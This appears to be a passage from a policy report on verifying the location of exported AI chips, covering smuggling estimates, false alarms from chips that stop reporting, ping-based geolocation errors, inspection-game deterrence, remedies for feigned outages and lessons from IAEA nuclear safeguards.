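The most detailed public estimate of diversion is in *Diversion and resale*, which the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its median estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s to China, or roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, or about 1.3% to 7%.

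| Assumed base rate | Where it comes from | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | The worked example | 16% |
| 1.3% | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 56% |
| 3% | Epoch AI's median | 75% |
| 7% | High end of Epoch AI's range | 88% |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI puts the detected share at 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a footnote, with a median of about 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. The total is twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted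 chips.

Even if Epoch AI's figure were precise, it would differ from the base rate an overseer needs, because it is a share of computing power rather than of chips, and smugglers favour powerful models. Epoch AI puts the number of physical chips at about 466,000. The worldwide total also includes chips that never left the United States, so the share is smaller than it would be among exports alone. A new registry, however, would contain few of the chips smuggled before it existed, so its base rate could start much lower. An older forecast by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, has a similar problem because it gives a share of new production rather than of all chips in use. CNAS calculated that smugglers might get at most about 4% of the AI chips produced worldwide to China in 2025.

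The biggest difficulty is that diversion is concentrated in a few customers. Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion cases covers about 157,000 chips, and two cases account for about 130,000 of them. If that pattern is typical, most customers have a base rate near zero, a few have a very high rate, and hardly any are close to the average.

One of those two cases is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. If smugglers took the other 50,000, the base rate for this customer would be about 37%, and under the rule in the example, 98% of its silent chips would be diverted chips. If there is an innocent explanation, the base rate could be zero. Nobody has proved the allegation, and Epoch AI's model allows for between 0 and 50,000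 diverted chips.

An overseer could measure the base rate by checking chips at random, whether or not they had gone silent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking operators to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. If 300 chips drawn at random from the whole registry all turned up, the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were missing. Lowering that bound to 0.2% would take about 1,500 chips. Both figures would be averages for the whole fleet, so the overseer would still need separate samples for customers it was worried about.

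The base rate will also change over time. If smugglers start to avoid registered chips for fear of detection, a larger share of the remaining flags will be false. An overseer that judged the scheme only by the share of flags that revealed a violation might then abandon it even though it was deterring smugglers.

### Why repeated misses are weaker evidence than they seem

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several missed reports in a row. Suppose that on a typical day one honest chip in 1,000 misses its report, or about 100 in a fleet of 100,000. If misses on different days were independent, an honest chip would have a one-in-a-billion chance of missing its reports on three given days in a row, and three straight misses would come close to proving a violation.

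But a chip with a broken power supply today will probably still have one tomorrow. If half of the silent honest chips are still silent the next day, the chance that an honest chip misses three in a row is about one in 4,000. That cuts the number of honest chips on the list on a typical day from 100 to 25, which is worthwhile, but three misses are still far from proof that a chip isn't honest.

Each extra day of silence is also weaker evidence of smuggling than the one before. Most chips silenced by a reboot or a loose cable will be back within a week, and the legitimate chips that are still silent will mostly be in storage or away for repair. Nearly all of those will stay silent the next day, and so will a smuggled chip, so another day of silence does little to distinguish them.

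Separate outages of the same chip aren't independent either, because faults cluster on a few bad servers. Lablup's records showed this, and *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for failures in AI clusters, cites earlier work with a similar finding. A third outage in three months is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if outages were independent.

### Counting flags by site

Faults also spread across neighbouring chips. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) models GPU failures using seven years of records from the Titan supercomputer, which had more than 30,000 GPUs over its life. Its premise is that nearby GPUs have similar heat conditions and so should fail in similar patterns.

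Ford, Labelle and colleagues, in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, studied Google's storage servers, which are only an analogy for AI chips. They grouped failures using a 120-second window. According to the summary in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), an unrelated failure had only a 0.068% chance of falling in a group of 10 or more. If ten chips at a site stop reporting within two minutes, they almost certainly stopped for the same reason, which could be a power cut or someone unplugging a rack to take it away.

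An overseer that ignores these links can become far too confident. In the worked example, one silent chip is 16% likely to have been diverted. If the overseer treated a second silent chip in the same server as independent evidence that someone had taken the server, it would raise that estimate to 95%, even though one loose cable could have silenced both chips.

Shared faults also make the monthly totals vary more. With independent faults, the 998 false flags in the example would typically vary by about 31. If faults always silenced chips in groups of 100, the typical variation would be about 314. A month with 1,500 false flags would then not be unusual, but an official who assumed independence might mistake it for a surge in smuggling.

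For these reasons, an overseer should open one case per site for chips that go silent together. The chips that are still reporting are also evidence. *An Internet Heartbeat* (2019), a proposal for machines to send out regular signals, notes that having more machines on a network makes it easier to tell when the network is down. If one chip is silent while 999 others at the site are reporting, the overseer can rule out a failure of the whole site's connection.

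If the overseer opens one case per site, it should still account for every chip before closing the case. Suppose 40 chips go silent, the operator replaces a switch, and 37 come back. The faulty switch explains the outage, but not why three chips are still silent after the repair. A smuggler could use a genuine outage as cover for removing a few chips, so the overseer should check every serial number when service returns.

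Some faults affect chips at many sites. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of data centres in space, warns that many machines can depend on one firmware image or one root key. It recommends testing a design against the loss of every machine that shares a firmware release. An overseer of chips on the ground could do the same exercise on paper. The overseer should also group flags by firmware version and verifier as well as by site.

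### Deciding as the evidence comes in

In the worked example, the overseer waits 30 days before looking at the results. With a sequential test, it could instead update the odds of diversion after each piece of evidence and stop as soon as the case is clear. Each update multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the chip has been diverted divided by its probability if the chip has not.

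The odds in the example start at 1 to 499. Going silent has a likelihood ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%), which raises the odds to 95 to 499, or a probability of 16%. Failing to provide proof has a ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), which raises the probability to 75%. If half of the honest chips recover each day and diverted chips never do, each further day of silence has a ratio of 2, so four more silent days also multiply the odds by 16. On these numbers, an overseer that can get an answer to a request for proof in a day should ask straight away instead of waiting four days.

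The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version of this test in the 1940s. The overseer chooses the false-alarm rate it will accept (α) and the share of violations it is willing to miss (β), and multiplies the likelihood ratios together as evidence arrives. It then compares the running product with two limits:

act if the product reaches (1 − β) / α

close the case if the product falls to β / (1 − α)

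The overseer keeps collecting evidence while the score is between the two limits. With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, the limits are 950 and about 0.05. A chip that has just gone silent scores 95, so the overseer waits. After four more silent days, or one failed request for proof, the score is 1,520 and the overseer acts.

These limits account for the overseer checking the evidence repeatedly, which a simple daily test does not. If an overseer ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every day, and the days were independent, it would flag about 26% of honest chips at least once in 30 days. Nuclear inspectors choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, and an overseer of chips should do the same before it knows which customers' chips have stopped sending attestations.

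A sequential test still goes wrong if the overseer uses the wrong ratios. Each ratio has to allow for what has already happened, so another day of silence counts for 2, not 1,000. It also has to allow for how often the chip normally reports. After each time slot, the outage detector described earlier updates the probability that a network is up, taking into account how much traffic the network usually sends. Silence from a busy network is stronger evidence of an outage than silence from a quiet one. Similarly, a day without reports is stronger evidence of a problem if the chip normally reports every hour than if it reports once a week.

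### Errors in ping-based location

A chip can report on time and still seem to be in the wrong place. These location errors have different causes from missing reports, so they need their own false-alarm rate. IAPS's implementation proposal, which draws on interviews with seven academics, describes how a location system could limit them.

Each landmark measures how long signals take to reach other landmarks at known distances. It then draws a curve that about 95% of those measurements fall below, and uses the curve to convert a chip's delay into the chip's maximum likely distance. For the other 5% of measurements, the true distance is greater than the curve allows. When this happens with a chip, the landmark draws too small a circle and may rule out the building where the chip is. If errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten landmarks draws too small a circle.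 The system therefore shouldn't flag a chip just because one landmark disagrees with the rest.

When a landmark checks a chip, it typically sends 20 pings and keeps the fastest reply. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest reply is the closest to the true travel time. Under the fibre formula, every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the estimated distance. *BigBen* (2020) cites a survey of ping times across the internet in which about 5% of responses took at least five seconds. By the same formula, a chip that took five seconds to answer could be 500,000 km away, so its reply would not narrow down its location on Earth. A verifier that stopped listening after one second would record that chip as silent, and one that kept listening would learn only that the chip was working.

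IAPS bases much of its method on *BFT-PoLoc*, a study by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) at Witness Chain, a blockchain company. They tested their method on ordinary internet devices, not AI chips, measuring 450 devices in the United States and 206 in nearby countries that falsely claimed to be in the United States. They calculated how far each device could be from its claimed location and flagged it if that distance exceeded a threshold. The last column below applies their error rates to the fleet in the worked example, assuming that the 200 diverted chips still answer pings and claim to be at their approved sites.

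| Landmarks | Threshold | False claims caught | Honest devices flagged | Share of flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1,000 km | 100% | 5% | 4% |
| 450 | 1,500 km | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 37 | 1,000 km | 100% | 15% | 1% |
| 22 | 1,000 km | 100% | 20% | 1% |

Even the best of these results would give the overseer about 2,000 false flags and 180 true ones. Chips in data centres probably have better connections than the test devices, so the real false-alarm rate may be lower. But some smugglers would make more effort to avoid detection than was made in the test, for example by using fast private cable.

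Calibration accounts for much of the accuracy. With 450 landmarks and a 1,000 km threshold, the plain fibre formula, which makes no allowance for roundabout routes, would have flagged about 33% of the honest devices, compared with 5% for the calibrated curve.

IAPS is too optimistic about precision. It says that Sheng and colleagues demonstrated accuracy of about 100 km in the United States with 450 landmarks, but only 45% of the honest devices were located that accurately. A 1,000 km threshold may be enough to show that a chip in Dublin isn't in China. That threshold would not work in Taiwan, which is less than 200 km from the mainland at the closest point, and a 100 km threshold would have flagged more than half of the honest devices. IAPS does recommend more landmarks near such borders, and possibly authenticated satellite signals. Distinguishing between neighbouring buildings is harder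 still. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to a Tech Times report relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

To avoid unjustified penalties, IAPS advises comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. This should filter out temporary congestion, which could slow all 20 pings if the landmark sent them within a few seconds. It won't help an honest chip with a permanently bad connection, because its readings would be consistently suspicious. Sheng and colleagues found that some honest devices were hard to locate even with many landmarks, because they had poor links to neighbouring internet providers.

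For these chips, the overseer needs other evidence. IAPS suggests tracing the signals' route and asking the internet provider about its network. The overseer could also record normal ping times at each site soon after installation, once an inspector has confirmed that the chips are there. If a chip has always looked as if it might be 1,400 km away, it probably just has a bad connection, but the overseer should look for an explanation if the chip looked 80 km away until recently.

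## Game theory of deliberate silence

An operator that has diverted chips can choose whether to let them report, and it will choose with the overseer's likely response in mind. The false-alarm calculations left this out by treating smugglers' behaviour as fixed. Nobody seems to have published data on how often operators of AI chips fake outages, so the results below come from game-theoretic models, and most of the dollar figures are illustrative.

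### Why a violator would rather send nothing

An operator that has secretly sold 40 controlled chips can't let them report truthfully, so it could send false reports or none at all. A false report gives the verifier evidence to examine. The report may fail a signature check at once or conflict months later with another from the same chip, and the verifier can keep it to recheck when better ways to detect forgeries are found. A false report is also hard to explain innocently, and US export rules separately forbid false statements to BIS. Answering a ping-based location check is also risky, because a reply from the wrong country may help officials find the chip.

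Deliberate silence leaves none of this evidence and is hard to distinguish from genuine faults. In the worked example, 190 diverted chips went silent in the same month as 998 chips that had not been diverted.

The longer a chip stays silent, the less plausible a genuine fault becomes as the explanation, because most such faults end within a day or so, while a chip that has permanently left its approved site can never resume reporting. Once the overseer asks what happened, the operator has to admit the diversion, refuse to answer or give a false explanation that a network provider's or manufacturer's records can contradict. Asking promptly therefore removes much of the advantage of silence over a false report.

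### The deterrence condition

Game theorists have worked on a similar problem since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors recorded under a nuclear test ban. A tremor may be an earthquake or a secret test, much as a silent chip may be broken or stolen. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) allows for outcomes that are bad for both sides. These usually include catching a violator, since the inspector would have preferred no violation. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of the field, treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the party under test has a motive and can plan around the test.

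A simple version for silent chips needs four quantities:

- g is what the operator gains by diverting a chip;
- b is what it loses if the overseer catches it;
- q is the probability that the overseer inspects a silent chip;
- d is the probability that an inspection detects a diversion.

The overseer catches a silent, diverted chip with probability qd. The operator then loses b, and otherwise it gains g. Compliance brings no extra gain or loss, so the operator has no reason to divert the chip if

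(1 − qd) × g − qd × b ≤ 0

which rearranges to

qd ≥ g / (g + b)

If g is $30,000 and b is $270,000, g / (g + b) is 10%. If an inspection detects only half of all diversions, the overseer has to inspect 20% of silent chips. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a more general formula that reduces to g / (g + b) when inspections detect every diversion.

In the worked example, inspecting 20% of all 1,188 silent chips would mean checking about 238 a month. If the overseer first asked for proof, about 202 chips would remain unexplained. It would have to inspect 25% of those rather than 20%, because fake proof would already have cleared a fifth of the diverted chips, but that is only about 50 chips a month.

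The result depends heavily on g and b. The gain is the profit on a chip, not its price. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a reported order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server. A thief, having paid nothing, could gain the full $50,000, which would raise the threshold from 10% to about 16%. Stricter enforcement might also increase the gain by raising the price of smuggled chips.

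The loss deters diversion only if it follows detection. CNAS says that China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Suppose only one detected diversion in ten led to the $270,000 loss, and in the other nine the operator made no profit. The average loss would be $27,000 and the threshold would be 53%. Inspections that detect half of diversions would fall short of that even if the overseer visited every silent chip. The overseer should then spend its next dollar on better inspections or on prosecutions rather than on more inspections of the same kind.

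A smuggler who has already been paid may keep the money after being caught. The condition then becomes qd ≥ g / b, or about 11% in the example.

The penalty should also grow with the number of chips. If the total penalty were fixed at $10.8 million ($270,000 for each of 40 chips), an operator that diverted 400 chips would stand to gain $12 million, and the threshold would rise to 53%. Another reason is that, in von Stengel's model of repeated violations, proportional penalties let an inspector use the same inspection rate without knowing how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with.

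False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of complying. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include this effect. If an honest operator has a probability α of suffering a false alarm that costs it f, their condition becomes, in the notation used here,

qd ≥ (g + αf) / (g + b)

A 10% chance of a $30,000 false alarm would raise the threshold from 10% to 11%. The effect is small at these values, but an overseer that routinely shut down honest operators' chips would weaken their reason to stay honest.

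### Why it helps to announce the rule

Keeping the inspection rate secret may work worse than announcing it if the overseer decides each month whether inspections are worth their cost. If every operator complies, the inspections find nothing and the overseer is tempted to stop. Operators can foresee this, and some will start diverting chips. In the model, the only stable outcome is for operators to violate just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile.

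An overseer can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 20% of silent chips, and operators believe it, they comply because diversion is no longer worthwhile. The overseer then has to keep inspecting even though it expects to find nothing. Von Stengel shows that the inspector gains from committing, while the inspected party does no worse than before. The operator can't respond with an announcement of its own because, as Maschler points out, it has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break that promise.

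The commitment has to be believable. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that triggers inspections with a probability others can verify. An overseer of chips could publish the inspection rate and use a random draw that operators can check afterwards, while keeping secret which chips it will visit next. Announcing too low a rate would encourage diversion. If the overseer could inspect only 5% of silent chips, the operator in the example would expect to gain $22,500 per diverted chip, and could work this out from the announced rate.

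A fixed quota of visits is also risky if the operator can count them. Suppose an overseer has one visit a year for each site, visits never miss a violation in progress, and an operator can hide a violation once the month is over. With b nine times g, von Stengel's formula gives each month from January to November a 1-in-21 chance of the visit and December a 10-in-21 chance. Even with this schedule, the visit has a 52% chance of coming before December, and the operator can then safely divert chips in the remaining months.

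The overseer could instead decide at random each month whether to visit each site, with a separate chance of just over 10% for each and no annual limit. Each site would receive about 1.2 visits a year on average, which is only slightly more work, but no site could rule out a visit in any month. About 28% of sites would get no visit in a given year and 11% would get three or more. The total workload would still be fairly predictable if there were many sites.

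A stolen chip usually stays missing, so a later visit can still reveal the theft. Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) analyses games in which a violator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. In one example, a full count at the end of the year always reveals a violation, and the inspector can also make one surprise visit at the end of any of the first three quarters. If that visit always detects a violation already under way, the inspector's best plan is to choose those dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation then lasts 1.83 quarters on average, even if the violator picks the best time to start, compared with up to four quarters without the surprise visit.

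The operator complies if the penalty exceeds what it would earn in those 1.83 quarters. For a diverted chip that earned $5,000 a quarter, a penalty of about $9,200 would be enough. A penalty this small works only if the year-end count is certain to succeed, which it isn't if replica servers could fool it. But the best dates for the visit don't depend on the size of the gain or the penalty, which is useful because inspectors can often estimate these only very roughly, as Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge.

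### When silence counts as an admission

Inspection games model how an overseer should respond to a silent chip, while disclosure theory, a branch of economics, covers what it should infer from the silence. Suppose that each operator has a compliance quality between 0 and 1, such as the share of its chips that are where they should be, and can prove it at no cost. If the overseer assumes that silent operators are average, with a quality of 0.5, every operator above 0.5 will report. The average among the rest is 0.25, so those above 0.25 will report too. This continues until only the worst operators are silent, and the overseer can treat silence as guilt. Economists call this "unravelling" and credit it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

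Unravelling fails if some operators can't report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Similarly, an operator with something to hide can feign an outage and be mistaken for one whose chips or network really failed.

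A simple version of the model shows how much hiding to expect. Let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let each operator's report fail honestly with probability p, regardless of its quality. The overseer judges silent operators by their average quality. An operator that can report will hide if its quality is below some cut-off t, and at the cut-off it does equally well either way, so t must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

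t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p) × t]

The first term on top represents operators with honest failures, whose average quality is 1/2. The second represents those that hide, whose average quality is t/2. Multiplying out gives

(1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √p / (1 + √p)

Because quality is spread evenly, the share of operators who choose to hide, among those able to report, is also t. That share is 9% when the failure rate p is 1%, and 24% when p is 10%. The total share of silent operators, honest and dishonest, is √p. So when p is 1%, 10% of operators are silent, and only one in ten of those has a real fault.

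These percentages aren't forecasts. Most operators probably have all their chips in place, so far fewer would benefit from hiding than the even spread implies. The model covers a single report, whereas a real overseer can see how long a silence lasts and how often it recurs. It assumes that failures are equally common among good and bad operators and that the overseer knows the rate, and it leaves out inspections and penalties. The more reliable lesson is that a low rate of honest faults can make a much larger amount of deliberate silence possible, and that reducing honest faults also reduces hiding.

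Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, adds an investigator who may discover that a seller withheld information. In one version, the seller must refund the buyer's overpayment and pay a multiple of it in damages. If that multiple is nine, withholding stops being profitable only once the chance of discovery reaches 10%, the same threshold as in the inspection game. Below that threshold, higher damages can reduce disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. An overseer isn't a buyer, so this result may not carry over to chips. But an agency that earned money from silent operators might care less about why they were silent.

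The overseer also doesn't have to judge silent operators by their average quality. If it announced that it would assign each a quality of 0.03, only those below 0.03 would hide. But it would then treat every operator with a broken switch as one of the worst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation or as a procedural violation in itself. The procedural approach seems better for chips, because the overseer can penalise a failure to report or explain without claiming that the chips are gone.

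### Five remedies for feigned outages

An overseer can make feigned outages less attractive in several ways.

| Remedy | Effect on a violator | Burden on honest operators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for downtime, whatever the cause | Long silences become expensive | Grows with their faults | A violator may treat it as a business cost |
| Backup channel | Fewer honest faults to hide among | Cost of a second connection | Doesn't help if the chip itself fails |
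| Proof of cause | Must admit the diversion, refuse to answer or lie | Record-keeping | Some proof can be faked |
| Outage allowance | Gets some silence for free | Lower than without it | Violators can use it too |
| Random visits | Risks discovery whatever it says | Disruption and staff time | Expensive for the overseer |

A downtime charge doesn't require the overseer to prove intent. Some pollution regulators already make missing data costly. Baker and colleagues don't propose such a charge for AI chips, but they do suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't build up a serious violation out of many doubtful ones. One of their calculations uses an H100 rental price of $2 an hour. A charge at that rate would be $48 a day, or $17,520 for a chip silent all year. Subtracting this from the $30,000 gain lowers the required detection probability from 10% to about 4%.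 The charge alone wouldn't deter diversion, since it would take 625 days to cancel the gain. The overseer should also collect a deposit before delivery, because a shell company that has sold its chips is unlikely to pay a bill. A licence that expires on the chip itself would avoid the need to collect payment, but could stop honest users' work.

Backup channels make silence more informative. If a second route carried reports from 90% of the honest chips that would otherwise have gone silent, the false-alarm rate in the worked example would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of silent chips that were diverted would rise from 16% to 66%. For this to work, the second route must not depend on the same switch, power supply or internet provider as the first.

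In Dye's 1985 model, hiding is possible because someone with an honest reason for silence can't prove it. Proof of what caused a failure would remove that assumption. If operators could prove the cause of 95% of honest failures and nobody could fake the proof, the share of operators who hide at a 1% failure rate would fall from 9% to about 2%. The benefit shrinks as the proof gets easier to fake.

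An outage allowance mainly saves the operator and overseer from having to discuss short faults. The overseer should apply it to each chip, not to the whole fleet. If an operator with 1,000 chips could have 1% of them silent at any time, it could sell ten for $300,000 and never exceed the limit. If each chip could be silent for 1% of the year, a stolen chip would use up its allowance in four days. An operator could still misuse chips for short periods within the allowance, so the overseer should sometimes inspect chips that haven't exceeded it.

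Random visits are the most direct remedy, because they raise q even for operators with convincing paperwork, but it is hard to decide where to send a small number of inspectors. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies an inspector who can visit at most one of two parties in each period and wants to minimise violations over time. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* also considers two parties, but lets the inspector divide effort between them. It finds that the best division depends on whether extra effort brings increasing or diminishing returns.

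Suppose an overseer has ten inspector-days for two sites, and ten days at one site would detect a diversion there 60% of the time. If five days would detect it only 20% of the time, perhaps because inspectors have to count a whole hall before they can notice a gap, the overseer should pick one site at random and spend all ten days there. A diversion at either site then has a 30% chance of being detected. If five days would detect it 40% of the time, the overseer should spend five days at each site, which raises that chance to 40%.

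Requiring operators to prove why an attestation is missing seems the best remedy to start with, because it is cheap and makes a violator commit to an explanation. Backup channels are most valuable where honest faults are common. Neither remedy deters an operator that can fake its evidence, so an overseer always needs some random visits. Charging operators for downtime is also useful, but it is a poor substitute for finding out where the chips are.

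### Honest operators on poor networks

The main objection to charging for all downtime is that it falls hardest on honest operators with bad connections. At $48 a day, a chip that misses one day in 1,000 costs its operator about $18 a year. A chip that misses one day in ten costs $1,752, even if it never leaves its rack. Operators in poorer countries could pay far more than their competitors for faults they didn't cause. Inspection rules have a similar bias, because chips that often go silent will get more inspections.

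This is a strong objection to a flat charge. Besides being unfair, a charge that honest operators have to pay makes honesty less attractive, as in Avenhaus and Okada's condition. The $1,752 charge raises the required detection probability from about 4.2% to 4.7%. The larger danger is that operators on poor networks stop taking part in the scheme.

One reply is that the charge gives operators a reason to improve their connections. An operator with 1,000 chips would pay about $1.75 million a year at the higher rate, and a second connection would probably cost much less. This reply is reasonable for a large data centre in a city with several internet providers, but poor where a single provider serves the whole region or the government shuts the internet down.

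The overseer could also refund the charge when independent records confirm an outage and the chips later prove to be in place. Most honest operators would then lose only the use of their money for a few weeks. But honest operators may lack such records, so the overseer could run its own connection monitor at the site and pay for it from the charges it keeps.

The overseer could also set each site's allowance for missed attestations according to its normal rate of outages. This would avoid penalising a site for a network that has always been bad, but it would also reward an operator that let its connection look unreliable in the first few months. The overseer should therefore base the allowance on outages among other customers of the same provider, not on the operator's own record.

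Where no reliable connection exists, the overseer could let the operator choose random visits instead of the charge. An honest operator would have little to fear from a visit and would avoid paying for its provider's faults. A smuggler could choose visits too, so the overseer would have to visit often enough to meet the full 10% threshold without the charge.

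## How nuclear, fishing and pollution monitors treat missing data

Regulators in other fields have dealt with missing data for decades. Cameras fail in nuclear plants, ships stop transmitting their positions, and smokestack monitors break down while the power plant keeps running. In each case, regulators have had to decide who must explain the gap, by when, and what to assume until then. All the evidence in this section comes from these fields, so it applies to AI chips only by analogy.

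### When a nuclear camera or seal fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare the material at each plant with the operator's accounts. Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to preserve "continuity of knowledge", or confidence that nobody has moved or tampered with the material since inspectors last measured it. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again.

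When a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, the IAEA loses some of that confidence. Its *Safeguards Glossary* explains that such an anomaly doesn't necessarily mean anyone has removed material, and that inspectors finally resolve it by verifying the material itself. They can therefore determine whether any is missing without proving why the seal or camera failed.

The same approach would avoid much of the argument over feigned outages. An overseer that can't tell a real network fault from a fake one can still check whether the 40 silent chips are in their racks. Finding the chips proves less than finding the uranium, though. If all the uranium is still there after a gap, none of it has gone into a bomb, but a prohibited customer could have used the chips during the gap without moving them.

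Substitution would be easier to detect with chips than with uranium. A state can borrow nuclear material from one plant to hide a shortfall at another, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. A borrowed chip would sign its report with its own key, so the verifier would see the wrong identity. The overseer would have to request that signed report, because a replica could fool an inspector who only read the label.

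The IAEA also tries to make re-measurement rare. For material that is hard to re-verify, the agency normally uses two containment or surveillance measures, so that one can preserve continuity if the other fails. Cameras that transmit remotely keep their own recordings as a backup. They can also send regular "state of health" data, which helps the agency notice a fault or tampering in time to fix it. If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the agency expects notice by the fastest means available, unless it has agreed otherwise.

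A chip could likewise store signed reports during an outage and send them afterwards. These could show that it was running approved firmware, but not where it was, because ping-based location verification needs a live exchange with a landmark. To verify the chip's location during the outage, the overseer would need a second connection that still worked.

### Detection goals and the 1% false-alarm rate

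The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
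|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These times help determine how quickly the agency must be able to detect a diversion, and so how often it inspects. The deadline therefore depends on how soon the missing material could become dangerous. The chip deadlines discussed so far have depended mostly on how long accidental faults last, but an overseer needs to consider both. If a typical repair takes longer than the overseer can safely wait, the site needs a backup channel or an earlier visit rather than a longer deadline.

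No treaty has defined a significant quantity of chips. Suppose one set it at 1,000. Forty chips with missing attestations at one site would be below that threshold, but 25 sites with 40 each would reach it. The IAEA has a similar concern about "protracted diversion", in which a state removes a significant quantity in many small amounts. An overseer should therefore add up unexplained losses across sites and over time, even if no single loss would justify a visit.

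The IAEA generally chooses a small false-alarm probability, such as 1%, before it runs its statistical tests. It applies that probability to tests of material accounts, not to each camera or container. In the earlier worked example, a 1% rate for each chip produced about 1,000 false flags a month. If those chips were at 100 sites and the overseer applied the same rate to each site's total, it would get about one false flag a month.

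The agency also varies how many items its inspectors check. Its low, medium and high verification levels aim for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. Suppose a site with 1,000 chips has lost its connection for a month, and 40 of them are missing. An inspector would need to check about 6, 17 or 55 chips at random to have those chances of finding at least one missing. These figures assume that the inspector would recognise a replica left in a missing chip's place. The IAEA accounts for inspectors failing to recognise a defective item by combining the chance of selecting one with the chance of identifying it.

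### From an anomaly to the Board of Governors

If re-measurement isn't possible or leaves questions unanswered, the state has to help answer them. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that Iran's agreement requires it to send a special report "without delay" after any unusual incident that might have caused a loss of nuclear material.

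If the agency considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities, it can respond with a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine number of visits or the usual locations. The state and the agency must consult immediately, before any inspection takes place. If the matter is urgent, the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, can call on the state to act. The board can also find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

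The IAEA's test for a special inspection is useful for chips because the agency only has to show that it can't do its job with what the state has provided, not that anyone has taken anything. Under the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, a licence holder must notify BIS only when it has credible information that something has gone wrong. An unexplained gap could easily justify an inspection under the IAEA's test without requiring notification under the draft.

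### Iran since 2021

The IAEA's procedures depend on the state letting inspectors in. Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to reduce its compliance in 2019 and stopped carrying out its commitments altogether in February 2021.

At first, some cameras kept recording. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi reached a last-minute agreement in September 2021 to service them. But Iran's envoy said the IAEA would not get the memory cards until Iran resumed implementing the nuclear deal, according to Crisis Group. Because the recordings existed, the gap in the agency's knowledge could still be partly repaired.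 Crisis Group also reports that Grossi told the board his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge was falling.

In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran was making, as well as its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will not be able to recover this information.

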